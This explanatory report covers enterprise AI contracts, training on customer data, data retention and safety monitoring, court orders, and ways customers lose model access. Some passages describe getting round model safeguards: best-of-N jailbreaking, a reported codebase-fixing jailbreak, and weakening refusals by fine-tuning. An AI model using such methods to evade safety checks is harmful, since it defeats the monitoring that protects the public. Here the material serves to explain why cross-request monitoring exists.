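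The clause is less helpful for conclusions the model reached itself, because the customer never disclosed them. When the contract ends, OpenAI must delete Customer Content within thirty days, but hidden reasoning may not count as Customer Content. The May 2025 agreement also doesn't list confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination. A customer could argue that OpenAI's existing duties continue anyway, but it would be better not to depend on that argument.

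Fish shows that the labs have a motive to train on customers' hidden reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train competing models. But he has no evidence that either lab does train on it, and writes only that it is "entirely possible". The motive may also be weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can have its model reason about any public problem. Customers' hidden reasoning would mainly add their own facts, which the confidentiality clause protects best.

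### The evidence for the literal charge

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, found no evidence that the labs are literally stealing customers' intellectual property, at least in the way Karp seemed to suggest. Karp based the accusation on what customers had told him, and said many did not want to speak in public. Kahn also finds Karp inconsistent for wanting the labs to charge a share of the value they create instead of charging by the token, since a lab that carried out whole tasks for a fee would learn more about its customers' work.

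The labs use some customer data for purposes other than training. OpenAI and Anthropic study how people use their models for economic research, after removing names and other identifying details from the data. According to Kahn, this research covers consumer products and direct API traffic but not customers who come through a cloud platform.

The labs are unlikely to be secretly breaking their promises not to train on customer data on a large scale, because many employees would have to know, and banks and hospitals would leave if it came out. But the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to find any. OpenAI's standard agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration, so a customer with a good case might never present it in open court.

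### Partners that become competitors

A provider can gain from a customer's knowledge without training on the customer's data. Kahn describes "design partners", companies that test a lab's new models before release and often let the lab see a lot of how their business works. He thinks Karp has a point about these companies.

His main example is Figma, which makes software for designers. The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had been working with Figma and its rival Canva on a Claude design tool while Anthropic's chief product officer sat on Figma's board. Figma then pulled out of the launch, and the executive left the board. Figma thought the tool competed with its product much more directly than Anthropic had disclosed. Its chief executive, Dylan Field, said at a private event that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

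This is Figma's side, and Kahn's article includes no reply from Anthropic. In Anthropic's favour, Figma knew it was helping to build a design tool. Figma reportedly complained about how openly Anthropic described the tool, and is not reported to have accused Anthropic of training on its files. A ban on training would have made no difference, since a board member can learn a company's plans without reading its prompts.

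Two other accusations are weaker, because neither comes with proof that Anthropic misused a customer's data. Jason Calacanis, an early backer of Palantir, has alleged that Anthropic used data from Cursor, a heavy user of Claude, to develop its rival programming tool, Claude Code. Chamath Palihapitiya, also an early Palantir investor, has pointed out that Anthropic partnered with drug companies, including Eli Lilly, before announcing its own drug development programme. Anthropic describes the programme as a way to improve its scientific tools.

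Kahn distinguishes between entering an industry and building tools that help the industry use AI, and he thinks it far-fetched that Anthropic will make jumbo jets. That is less reassuring for a software company than for Boeing, because a software company sells tools.

### Engineers who work on site

AI companies increasingly send engineers to work inside large customers and fit models to their systems. Palantir popularized the practice, and its CEO, Alex Karp, told CNBC that "the whole secret of Palantir is the forward deployed model". In the same interview, he seemed to accuse rivals of using a fake version of it to sell tokens and take the customer's know-how. OpenAI and Anthropic employ such engineers.

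Engineers whom a provider embeds with a customer may learn more than any log of prompts would show. An engineer who spends six months at a bank finds out which checks its traders skip, which data nobody trusts and why the last system failed. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no clause about embedded engineers, so its general terms apply. The confidentiality clause forbids the engineer to use the bank's secrets elsewhere, but the engineer can't unlearn a good way to organise a project, and it is hard to separate the bank's secrets from the engineer's own experience.

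Ownership of the engineer's work is also unclear. The agreement gives the customer the model's output, but code that an engineer writes by hand is neither Input nor Output. If the engineer builds a connector between the model and the bank's trading records, OpenAI might want to offer something similar to the next bank. The feedback clause may also help OpenAI, because bank employees who tell the engineer where the model goes wrong are arguably giving feedback about the service. These are the corrections Nadella worries about. Customers should ask Palantir the same questions, since its engineers learn just as much.

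### Clauses to ask for, and what remains hidden

The American government got better terms from OpenAI than the standard agreement offers, so its version is a useful model for other large buyers. A buyer should ask for the following:

- **A ban on training any model.** The standard agreement forbids using content to "develop or improve the Services". The government's version also forbids using it to train any models or for commercial advantage, except for work done solely for the customer.
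- **A wider definition of customer content.** It should include hidden reasoning, ratings, corrections and anything derived from them.
- **Opt-in by signature.** A named officer should have to sign before the provider may train on anything, so that changing a setting or sharing a GPT is not enough.
- **Confidentiality after the contract ends.** The government's version includes this.
- **No material changes without both signatures.** The government's version includes this as well.
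- **Rules for engineers and partners.** The contract should settle who owns the code, what engineers may reuse and whether they may move straight to a competitor's project. A close partner should also ask for notice before the provider launches a rival product.

These terms belong in the signed order form, which takes precedence over OpenAI's other documents under the agreement. Smaller customers will have less bargaining power and may get only some of these terms.

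Checking that the provider keeps its word is harder. OpenAI gives customers independent auditors' reports on request, but these assess its security controls. The government's version also allows inspections where data protection law requires them, at most once a year and at the customer's expense. These cover only personal data, so a manufacturer would have no right to inspect how OpenAI handled a secret chemical process. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the results of an inspection are OpenAI's confidential information, so the customer can't publish them.

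A customer can run a small test by putting invented facts into its prompts and asking later models about them. If a later model states that a nonexistent product called Velmora 9 failed its safety trial, the customer has good reason to ask questions. A model's failure to reproduce the invented fact is only weak evidence that the provider didn't train on the prompts, because models often fail to memorise a passage that appears only once in their training data, and training on corrections can improve a model's judgement without enabling it to quote the text.

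Compensation would be limited even if a customer could prove a breach. The May 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits when OpenAI breaches confidentiality, but generally caps OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A company that paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and lost a trade secret worth $50 million through an ordinary mistake by OpenAI could recover at most $200,000.

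## Checking what a provider stores and who can read it

A provider can keep every prompt for years without training on any of them. OpenAI's *Your data*, part of its API documentation, lists 28 functions that a customer's software can call. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from any of them, but its retention periods range from none to "Until deleted". While a prompt is stored, a hacker could steal it, an employee could read it or a court could order the provider to hand it over, even if the provider keeps a promise not to train on it.

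Providers address this risk with zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. OpenAI offers it only to approved customers, and the promise has exceptions.

### One prompt, four routes

Suppose an employee at a bank asks a model to summarise a complaint and pastes in the customer's name, income and account history.

If the bank uses OpenAI's API, its software encrypts the request before sending it, and OpenAI or a contractor decrypts it on arrival. The model processes the text, and automated classifiers check it for abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompt and reply in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm. OpenAI's reviewers may read the log when they investigate abuse. Some API functions also save the exchange for at least 30 days so that the bank's software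 can retrieve it later. The machine that ran the model may hold an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours.

Zero data retention removes the text from the log and stops the exchange from being saved, but the cache can remain. Zero data retention also doesn't cover uploaded files, stored conversations or hosted agents. If the bank's software had uploaded the complaint to OpenAI's file store, the file would stay there until the bank deleted it or it reached an expiry date the bank had set. If the model calls an outside company's tool, that company's storage rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

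On a cloud platform, the prompt goes to the cloud company. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, for all models before Claude Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock did not send prompts outside Amazon's own systems and stored nothing by default. Many companies' lawyers and security teams had approved Bedrock on that basis.

The host of an open-weight model also decrypts the prompt, runs the model and decides what to log, how long to keep the logs and which of its staff can read them. Some customers reach the host through a gateway run by a second company, which may also keep a copy. There is no standard retention period, so the bank has to read each company's terms.

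If the bank runs the model on its own hardware, no outside company receives the prompt. The weights don't record the prompt, but the software around them usually does. The complaint may end up in the employee's chat history, an error log and a backup, where the bank's administrators can read it. The bank decides how long to keep these copies, subject to any rules on keeping business records.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

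On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said the company would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Customers could still use older models with zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode agreements enterprises had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out.

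Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. The series is plainly an attack, even though any single version may look like an odd question. Spies and extortionists can also spread a campaign over many sessions and accounts. A system that discards each request after checking it can't compare requests to find these patterns.

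OpenAI identifies the same problem. This supports Anthropic's case because OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked the rule. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But neither lab's announcement of its new safeguards gives figures for how many attacks stored prompts have helped to catch.

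Anthropic promised to use the stored text only for safety and to log each time a reviewer opened it. In June it stated that employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. Anthropic's later *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is looser. It lists a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when employees can review a conversation, and no longer mentions tools that stop reviewers from copying text. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but a customer that cares about these limits should have them in its contract.

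Ordinary legal demands are a better reason for concern about government access to customers' data than the 30-day period in the rule. Forrester suggests that the rule brings the data closer to the government, because a White House order on AI sets the same period. But that order concerns developers sharing models with the government before release, so the matching number is weak evidence of any link to customers' prompts.

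### The setting on Bedrock

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic wrote in its June notice that the retained data "stays in your AWS environment", and a later version of the notice still says it stays in AWS. The arrangement may have changed after June, but customers should get Amazon to confirm in writing where their prompts and outputs go.

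Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that the change destroyed Bedrock's value as neutral ground between companies and model developers. He also criticised Amazon for launching the setting in the same minute as the models, without warning security teams, and for putting the instructions for blocking it across an organisation in an obscure part of the documentation. Amazon also recorded changes to the setting in a different event stream from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a bank's existing alarms could miss them.

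A European bank would also have to add Anthropic to its list of data processors and might have to amend contracts with its own clients. A hospital's agreement with Amazon on health data did not necessarily cover Anthropic. When Anthropic withdrew both models three days after launch, InfoQ advised customers to restore zero retention if they had switched the setting on, because they could otherwise keep sharing data unintentionally.

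*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models because of the data retention rule. Microsoft was selling Fable 5 through its Foundry platform at the time, so it had little reason to look for an excuse to avoid Claude. European data protection law allows a processor to store personal data under suitable conditions, so Willing goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates it. But meeting those conditions takes legal work that many customers had chosen zero retention to avoid.

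Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests without letting its staff read the requests.

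*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, draws on OpenAI's guide to explain how some exchanges are stored. When a classifier flags an exchange as suspicious, or the system selects one as part of a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is. If the customer has switched on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

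OpenAI's software can later compare related records. OpenAI states in *Pacing our model development* that its systems discard the text after analysis and keep only narrow signals about any abuse. OpenAI's staff see an alert's type and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the underlying text to appeal.

In the bank's case, the system would probably not store the text of an ordinary complaint summary unless it happened to sample that exchange. If a thief used an employee's login to ask how to break into the bank's payment system, the exchange would probably end up in the bank's storage for its security team to read.

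### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its policy on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards together with Fable 5.1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. It conceded that many regulated companies found the June rule hard to accept. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

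The customer still stores its prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, but can keep them in its own cloud account. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on one by Bloomberg, Anthropic's software runs in the customer's cloud and scans the stored text every 15 minutes for signs of cyberattacks. Anthropic says it also looks for attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. If the software finds something, it alerts the customer, whose staff read the text and decide what to do. Anthropic learns that there may be a threat but does not see the prompts.

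Customers must choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. A bank that chooses only customer-owned storage may have its logs in its own account without the other two protections, so its security team should check all three. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

Both systems require the customer to investigate possible misuse, which the lab used to do. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says of OpenAI's system that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank has a team that can respond to an alert overnight, but a small law firm may not. Customer review also works poorly if the customer is misusing the model, which is a good reason for the labs to keep receiving some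 information about possible misuse.

### What customers could use by the end of November

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. Anthropic began rolling out its system to its first customers on 23 November, as Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports. Because both rollouts were gradual, a customer could not assume at the end of November that it had access to either system.

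In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the retention rule, still gave 30-day storage as the default. By then the list included Fable 5.2.

| Option | What text is kept | Where | Which of the lab's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | All of it, for at least 30 days | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
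| Anthropic's temporary zero retention for Fable | None | Nowhere | None |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | All of it, for 30 days | Customer's cloud account | None |
| OpenAI's API default | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, plus anything a function saves | OpenAI | Reviewers investigating abuse |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges, for 30 days | Customer's cloud account | None |
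| OpenAI's Private Retention | Flagged and sampled exchanges, encrypted | OpenAI | None, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Exchanges flagged as possible violations | OpenAI | Reviewers |

OpenAI's zero retention has one exception that customers cannot negotiate away. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any flagged images for manual review, because American law requires it to report such material. A hospital that sends medical photographs of children should ask what happens if the classifier flags one by mistake.

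The last two rows of the table matter even to customers that OpenAI has already approved for zero retention. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, with advance written notice, and apply Private Retention instead. It can also apply Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic can likewise change or withdraw its temporary arrangement, which covers customers' internal business applications and some products built on Claude. An organisation that can't legally let a provider store any of its data needs a second model ready in case a provider makes such a change.

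### Whether data in the customer's cloud is still retained

In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) objected to Anthropic's plan before the company announced it. The newsletter argued that Anthropic had changed where the mandatory copy is stored but still required one. Willing's headline, that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, was therefore wrong about the permanent system. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says more accurately that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

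The objection applies to OpenAI too because, as Gogia points out, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some record of it. But OpenAI's system stores only the exchanges it flags or samples, while Anthropic's stores all of them. Anthropic's record should make it easier to reconstruct an attack whose first steps looked harmless. It also gives a hacker who breaks into the customer's account a month of everything employees asked the model.

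For most companies the move is still an improvement. The bank already keeps customers' account histories in its own systems, so it has experience protecting this kind of data. It can decide who has access, and it avoids sending confidential text to a new company's reviewers. A law firm that has promised a client it will keep no copy benefits much less.

The storage that both labs support belongs to American cloud companies, so US authorities could still use the CLOUD Act to compel disclosure of a European ministry's prompts. Even a customer that holds its own keys has to trust that the provider keeps no other copy of the data.

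### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a provider's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence that the model reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted.

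The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. Team was a paid product for businesses, so OpenAI had to keep data indefinitely for some companies that had a no-training promise and a normal deletion period, because of a lawsuit they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. That November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

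Zero retention protected API customers in this case because the provider had no stored text to preserve. A customer that holds its own logs is probably also better protected than one whose provider holds them, since an order against the provider would not automatically reach the customer's account. But if the customer is sued, it may have to preserve and produce those logs.

### Heppner and consumer accounts

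*United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, concerned a person's own use of a consumer account. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home. Heppner argued that prosecutors could not use the documents because they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers.

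Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, disagreed. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and outputs, train on them and disclose them to others, including the government. Rakoff also refused to protect the documents as lawyers' preparation for a trial, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to make them. He suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

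Prosecutors got the documents from Heppner's own devices, so zero retention at Anthropic would not have protected them. The privacy policy mattered because it weakened his claim that the conversations were confidential. A business account with strict terms would help on that point, but Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer, and the account wouldn't be evidence that counsel had directed the work. Companies should therefore have their lawyers set up and supervise any use of AI on a legal dispute.

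The bank's zero-retention agreement doesn't cover employees' private accounts, and a complaint pasted into one may stay there for years. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* set a retention period of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't.

### Questions to put in writing

A promise of "zero retention" on a sales page leaves most of these details open. Before employees send sensitive text to a model, the buyer should get written answers to the following questions for its own account.

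1. Which models and functions does zero retention cover, and has the provider switched it on for every project that needs it?
2. Can the provider end zero retention for a model or a customer? How much notice must it give, and can the buyer stop using the model before the change takes effect?
3. Does safety monitoring store all exchanges or only some? Where do they go, when do they expire, and may the buyer delete them sooner?
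4. Who holds the encryption keys, and can the provider read stored text without the buyer's key?
5. Which people outside the organisation may read prompts or replies, for what reasons, and will the buyer get a record of each time they do?
6. What does the provider learn from a safety alert, and can it suspend the account before the buyer has had a chance to explain?
7. Which other companies receive the text, including cloud platforms, gateways and outside tools? Forrester warns that a software supplier can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, so suppliers should have to give notice before they change models or storage terms.
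8. If a court or government demands the buyer's data or orders the provider to preserve it, will the provider tell the buyer when the law allows?

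## Judging how access to a model could be lost

An organisation that rents a model can lose it even if the provider keeps every promise about data. A government may order the provider to withdraw the model. The provider may cut off a customer or retire the model, or the two may fall out over how the customer wants to use it. All of these have happened since the start of 2025, some within hours and some after months of warning.

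### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

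Anthropic evidently had no quick way to tell which users were American, and a bank that buys access for 20,000 employees might also struggle to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls might let a provider keep serving Americans under a similar order, but a multinational's staff in Frankfurt and Bangalore would still lose the model.

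The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the method had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If Anthropic's account of its own product is right, customers lost access to a model over something a rival's model could also do, and they could not have foreseen this by checking Anthropic's contracts or finances.

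Both models returned on 1 July. The disruption was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models kept working and few customers can have come to depend on a product in three days. An order against a model that customers had used for a year would do much more damage. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's new powers over releases as de facto licensing, which suggests that buyers should not treat the June disruption as a freak event.

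Another Lawfare article notes that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model. The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model any enterprise could run on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these releases as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but Zhipu must have trained its model well before the order. Saif Khan predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world will now lean towards Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin".

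### Vendors that cut off customers or retire models

Windsurf, which makes an AI programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, though the purchase never went through. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TechCrunch that it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that hosted Claude, and let its users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

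Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a rival, but no similar reason applies to cutting off a hospital. The case matters more to software companies whose products overlap with Claude, and to their customers, who may find that a tool they pay for suddenly works less well because of a dispute between two other firms.

Providers retire models far more often than they cut off customers, and they usually give more warning. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API that July, less than five months after launching it. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

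When a provider retires a model, the replacement is normally better on average, but it may handle a particular job differently. Suppose a benefits agency has spent six months checking that a model explains benefit decisions correctly in letters to claimants. The agency has to check the new model too, and 60 days may not be enough. An agency with its own copy of an open-weight model can choose when to change, but it can also wait too long and end up with an old model that nobody maintains.

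### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department used Claude on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

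*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the government based the designation on two laws, one for defence purchases and one for federal purchases of information technology. Anthropic challenged it in court on 9 March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, so a defence contractor should have its lawyers check the state of both cases before it uses Claude on government work.

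The contractor's position differs from Windsurf's. Anthropic was willing to keep selling to the contractor, but the contractor's most important customer objected to Anthropic as a supplier. A company that works for several governments could face conflicting demands of this kind, and it can't resolve them by negotiating with the AI provider.

### Whether holding the weights settles disputes over use

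Grogan argues that open-weight models spare governments such disputes, because "what cannot be withdrawn by a vendor's API policy cannot be taken away". A government that holds the weights would no longer depend on a vendor's rules, finances or security-cleared staff.

The argument is right that a vendor has little practical power over a model once a customer has downloaded it. The developer can't see what the customer does with the model and can't switch it off. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but the customer can usually weaken those refusals by fine-tuning. If the Pentagon had used an open-weight model under the MIT licence, it would not have had to negotiate with the developer over how it could use the model.

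Other licences restrict use. Meta's policy for Llama prohibits military applications, but Meta made an exception in November 2024 for American defence agencies and their contractors. That same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama. A state therefore loses little by ignoring the licence, but law-abiding ministries and banks still have to check what it permits.

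Holding the weights also doesn't help when a government bans a model, rather than the developer withdrawing it. If the Pentagon forbade contractors to use Kimi on defence work, a contractor's copy would still run, but using it for that work would breach the contract. The supply-chain designation was this kind of ban, so contractors might have had to stop using Claude even if Anthropic had published its weights years earlier.

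Grogan's argument also requires a wider choice of models than existed. He writes that open models had already reached frontier performance, but also that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from China. In March 2026, before Ergo improved the options, an American commander who wanted to escape Anthropic's rules could have chosen a weaker American model or a Chinese one that the Pentagon was unlikely to allow on a classified network.

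Even with a perfect open-weight model, lawmakers, courts and officials would still have to decide whether an army should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. No vendor would have a veto. Grogan counts that as a gain for the state, but a citizen worried about surveillance might reasonably disagree.

### What a copy protects

The table compares a rented proprietary model with an open-weight model that the customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

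| Event | Rented proprietary model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A government orders the developer to withdraw the model | Can stop the same day | Existing copy keeps running |
| The developer cuts off the customer | Stops when the notice runs out | Keeps running without the developer's support |
| The developer retires the model | Stops on the announced date | Keeps running while the customer maintains it |
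| The developer objects to the customer's work | Developer can suspend the account | Developer can enforce its licence only through the courts |
| The customer's own government bans the model | Customer must stop | Customer must stop |
| The developer stops publishing weights | Not affected | No successor, so the copy slowly becomes outdated |
| The customer's chips fail or it needs more of them | Provider's problem | Customer has to find replacements |

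A customer of a hosted open-weight service falls between the two columns. If its host closed the account, the customer would need time to find another host or enough hardware to run the model itself.

The last two rows matter most over several years. A second Lawfare article compares Chinese open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries. Ethiopia came to depend on one Chinese supplier and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is useful for a country whose chips, cloud and engineers all come from the company that published the model, but less so for a German insurer that runs Kimi on servers it already owns.

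### China's draft export controls

The strongest open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese companies, so a customer that relies on them needs to know whether Beijing will keep allowing their release. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China was considering export controls on its own models. The commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also a Washington think tank, compares the idea of export controls to the American order against Anthropic.

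Ten days after the Reuters report, as CNAS recounts, Xi Jinping urged a conference audience in Shanghai to take a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open-source AI. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before. In the same speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. CNAS expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because Beijing can't control who adapts a published model for cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons.

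Beijing has good reasons to let companies keep publishing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to tune their products for. They see the government moving towards a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

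Fear of dissent at home is a less likely reason for China to clamp down on open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* argues that officials are confident in their existing controls, since people in China have to verify their identity to get online and to post on large platforms. Officials have publicly cited cyberattacks as the danger.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), from Reuters, reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. It also exempts technology that is already public, so copies of Kimi K3 that customers have downloaded should not be affected.

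This split is awkward for foreign customers. A European bank could keep sending its prompts to Moonshot in China, the arrangement its security team would like least. If it instead ran the next Kimi on its own servers, the prompts would stay in the bank, but the draft regulates that kind of use.

The draft makes allowances for open releases. AsiaOne reports simplified licences for exports of open-source technology, while *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes the licences as automatic. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's new weights became available for download while the ministries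 were consulting on the draft. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

The worrying parts of China's draft export controls concern the most capable models. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state media outlet Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes reports that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose programming model can do both to some extent, so the ministries could interpret the rules to cover almost any frontier model or very few. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the target is the top-ranked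 models, which are the ones foreign customers most want to download.

Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS later in October, describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open-weight models. The releases that followed suggest that China still allows them. But since 16 October companies have had to register certain transfers abroad, which gives officials a list of planned releases and a convenient point at which to stop one. The consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Even if the final rules are lenient, Beijing might delay or hold back a particular model, perhaps because of its hacking ability. A general ban seems less likely while open releases still win China users and help its chipmakers.

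### The American dispute over open weights

American policy could also reduce the supply of open-weight models, either by discouraging American companies from publishing weights or by restricting the use of Chinese ones. On 24 July 2026 technology companies argued against restrictions in an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open-weight models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. It also treats dependence on a few AI providers as a risk in itself. Nvidia published the letter too, and both companies gain when customers choose open weights.

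The companies had a good recent example in the June withdrawal, when a single order took a model away from every customer. No order could have done that to a model on thousands of private servers. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this drawback central to his reply. If a developer discovers after releasing a model's weights that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can't recall the copies. With a hosted model, it can add a safeguard, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic sells hosted models and would lose business to good free ones, but his point about recall is still true. Attackers get the same permanent access that customers value in an open-weight model.

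In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic also warns that authoritarian states could use powerful AI for military superiority and repression. It says that whether these states release the weights is irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. This argument supports slowing the training of such models, but it gives little reason to stop an American company from downloading one that already exists.

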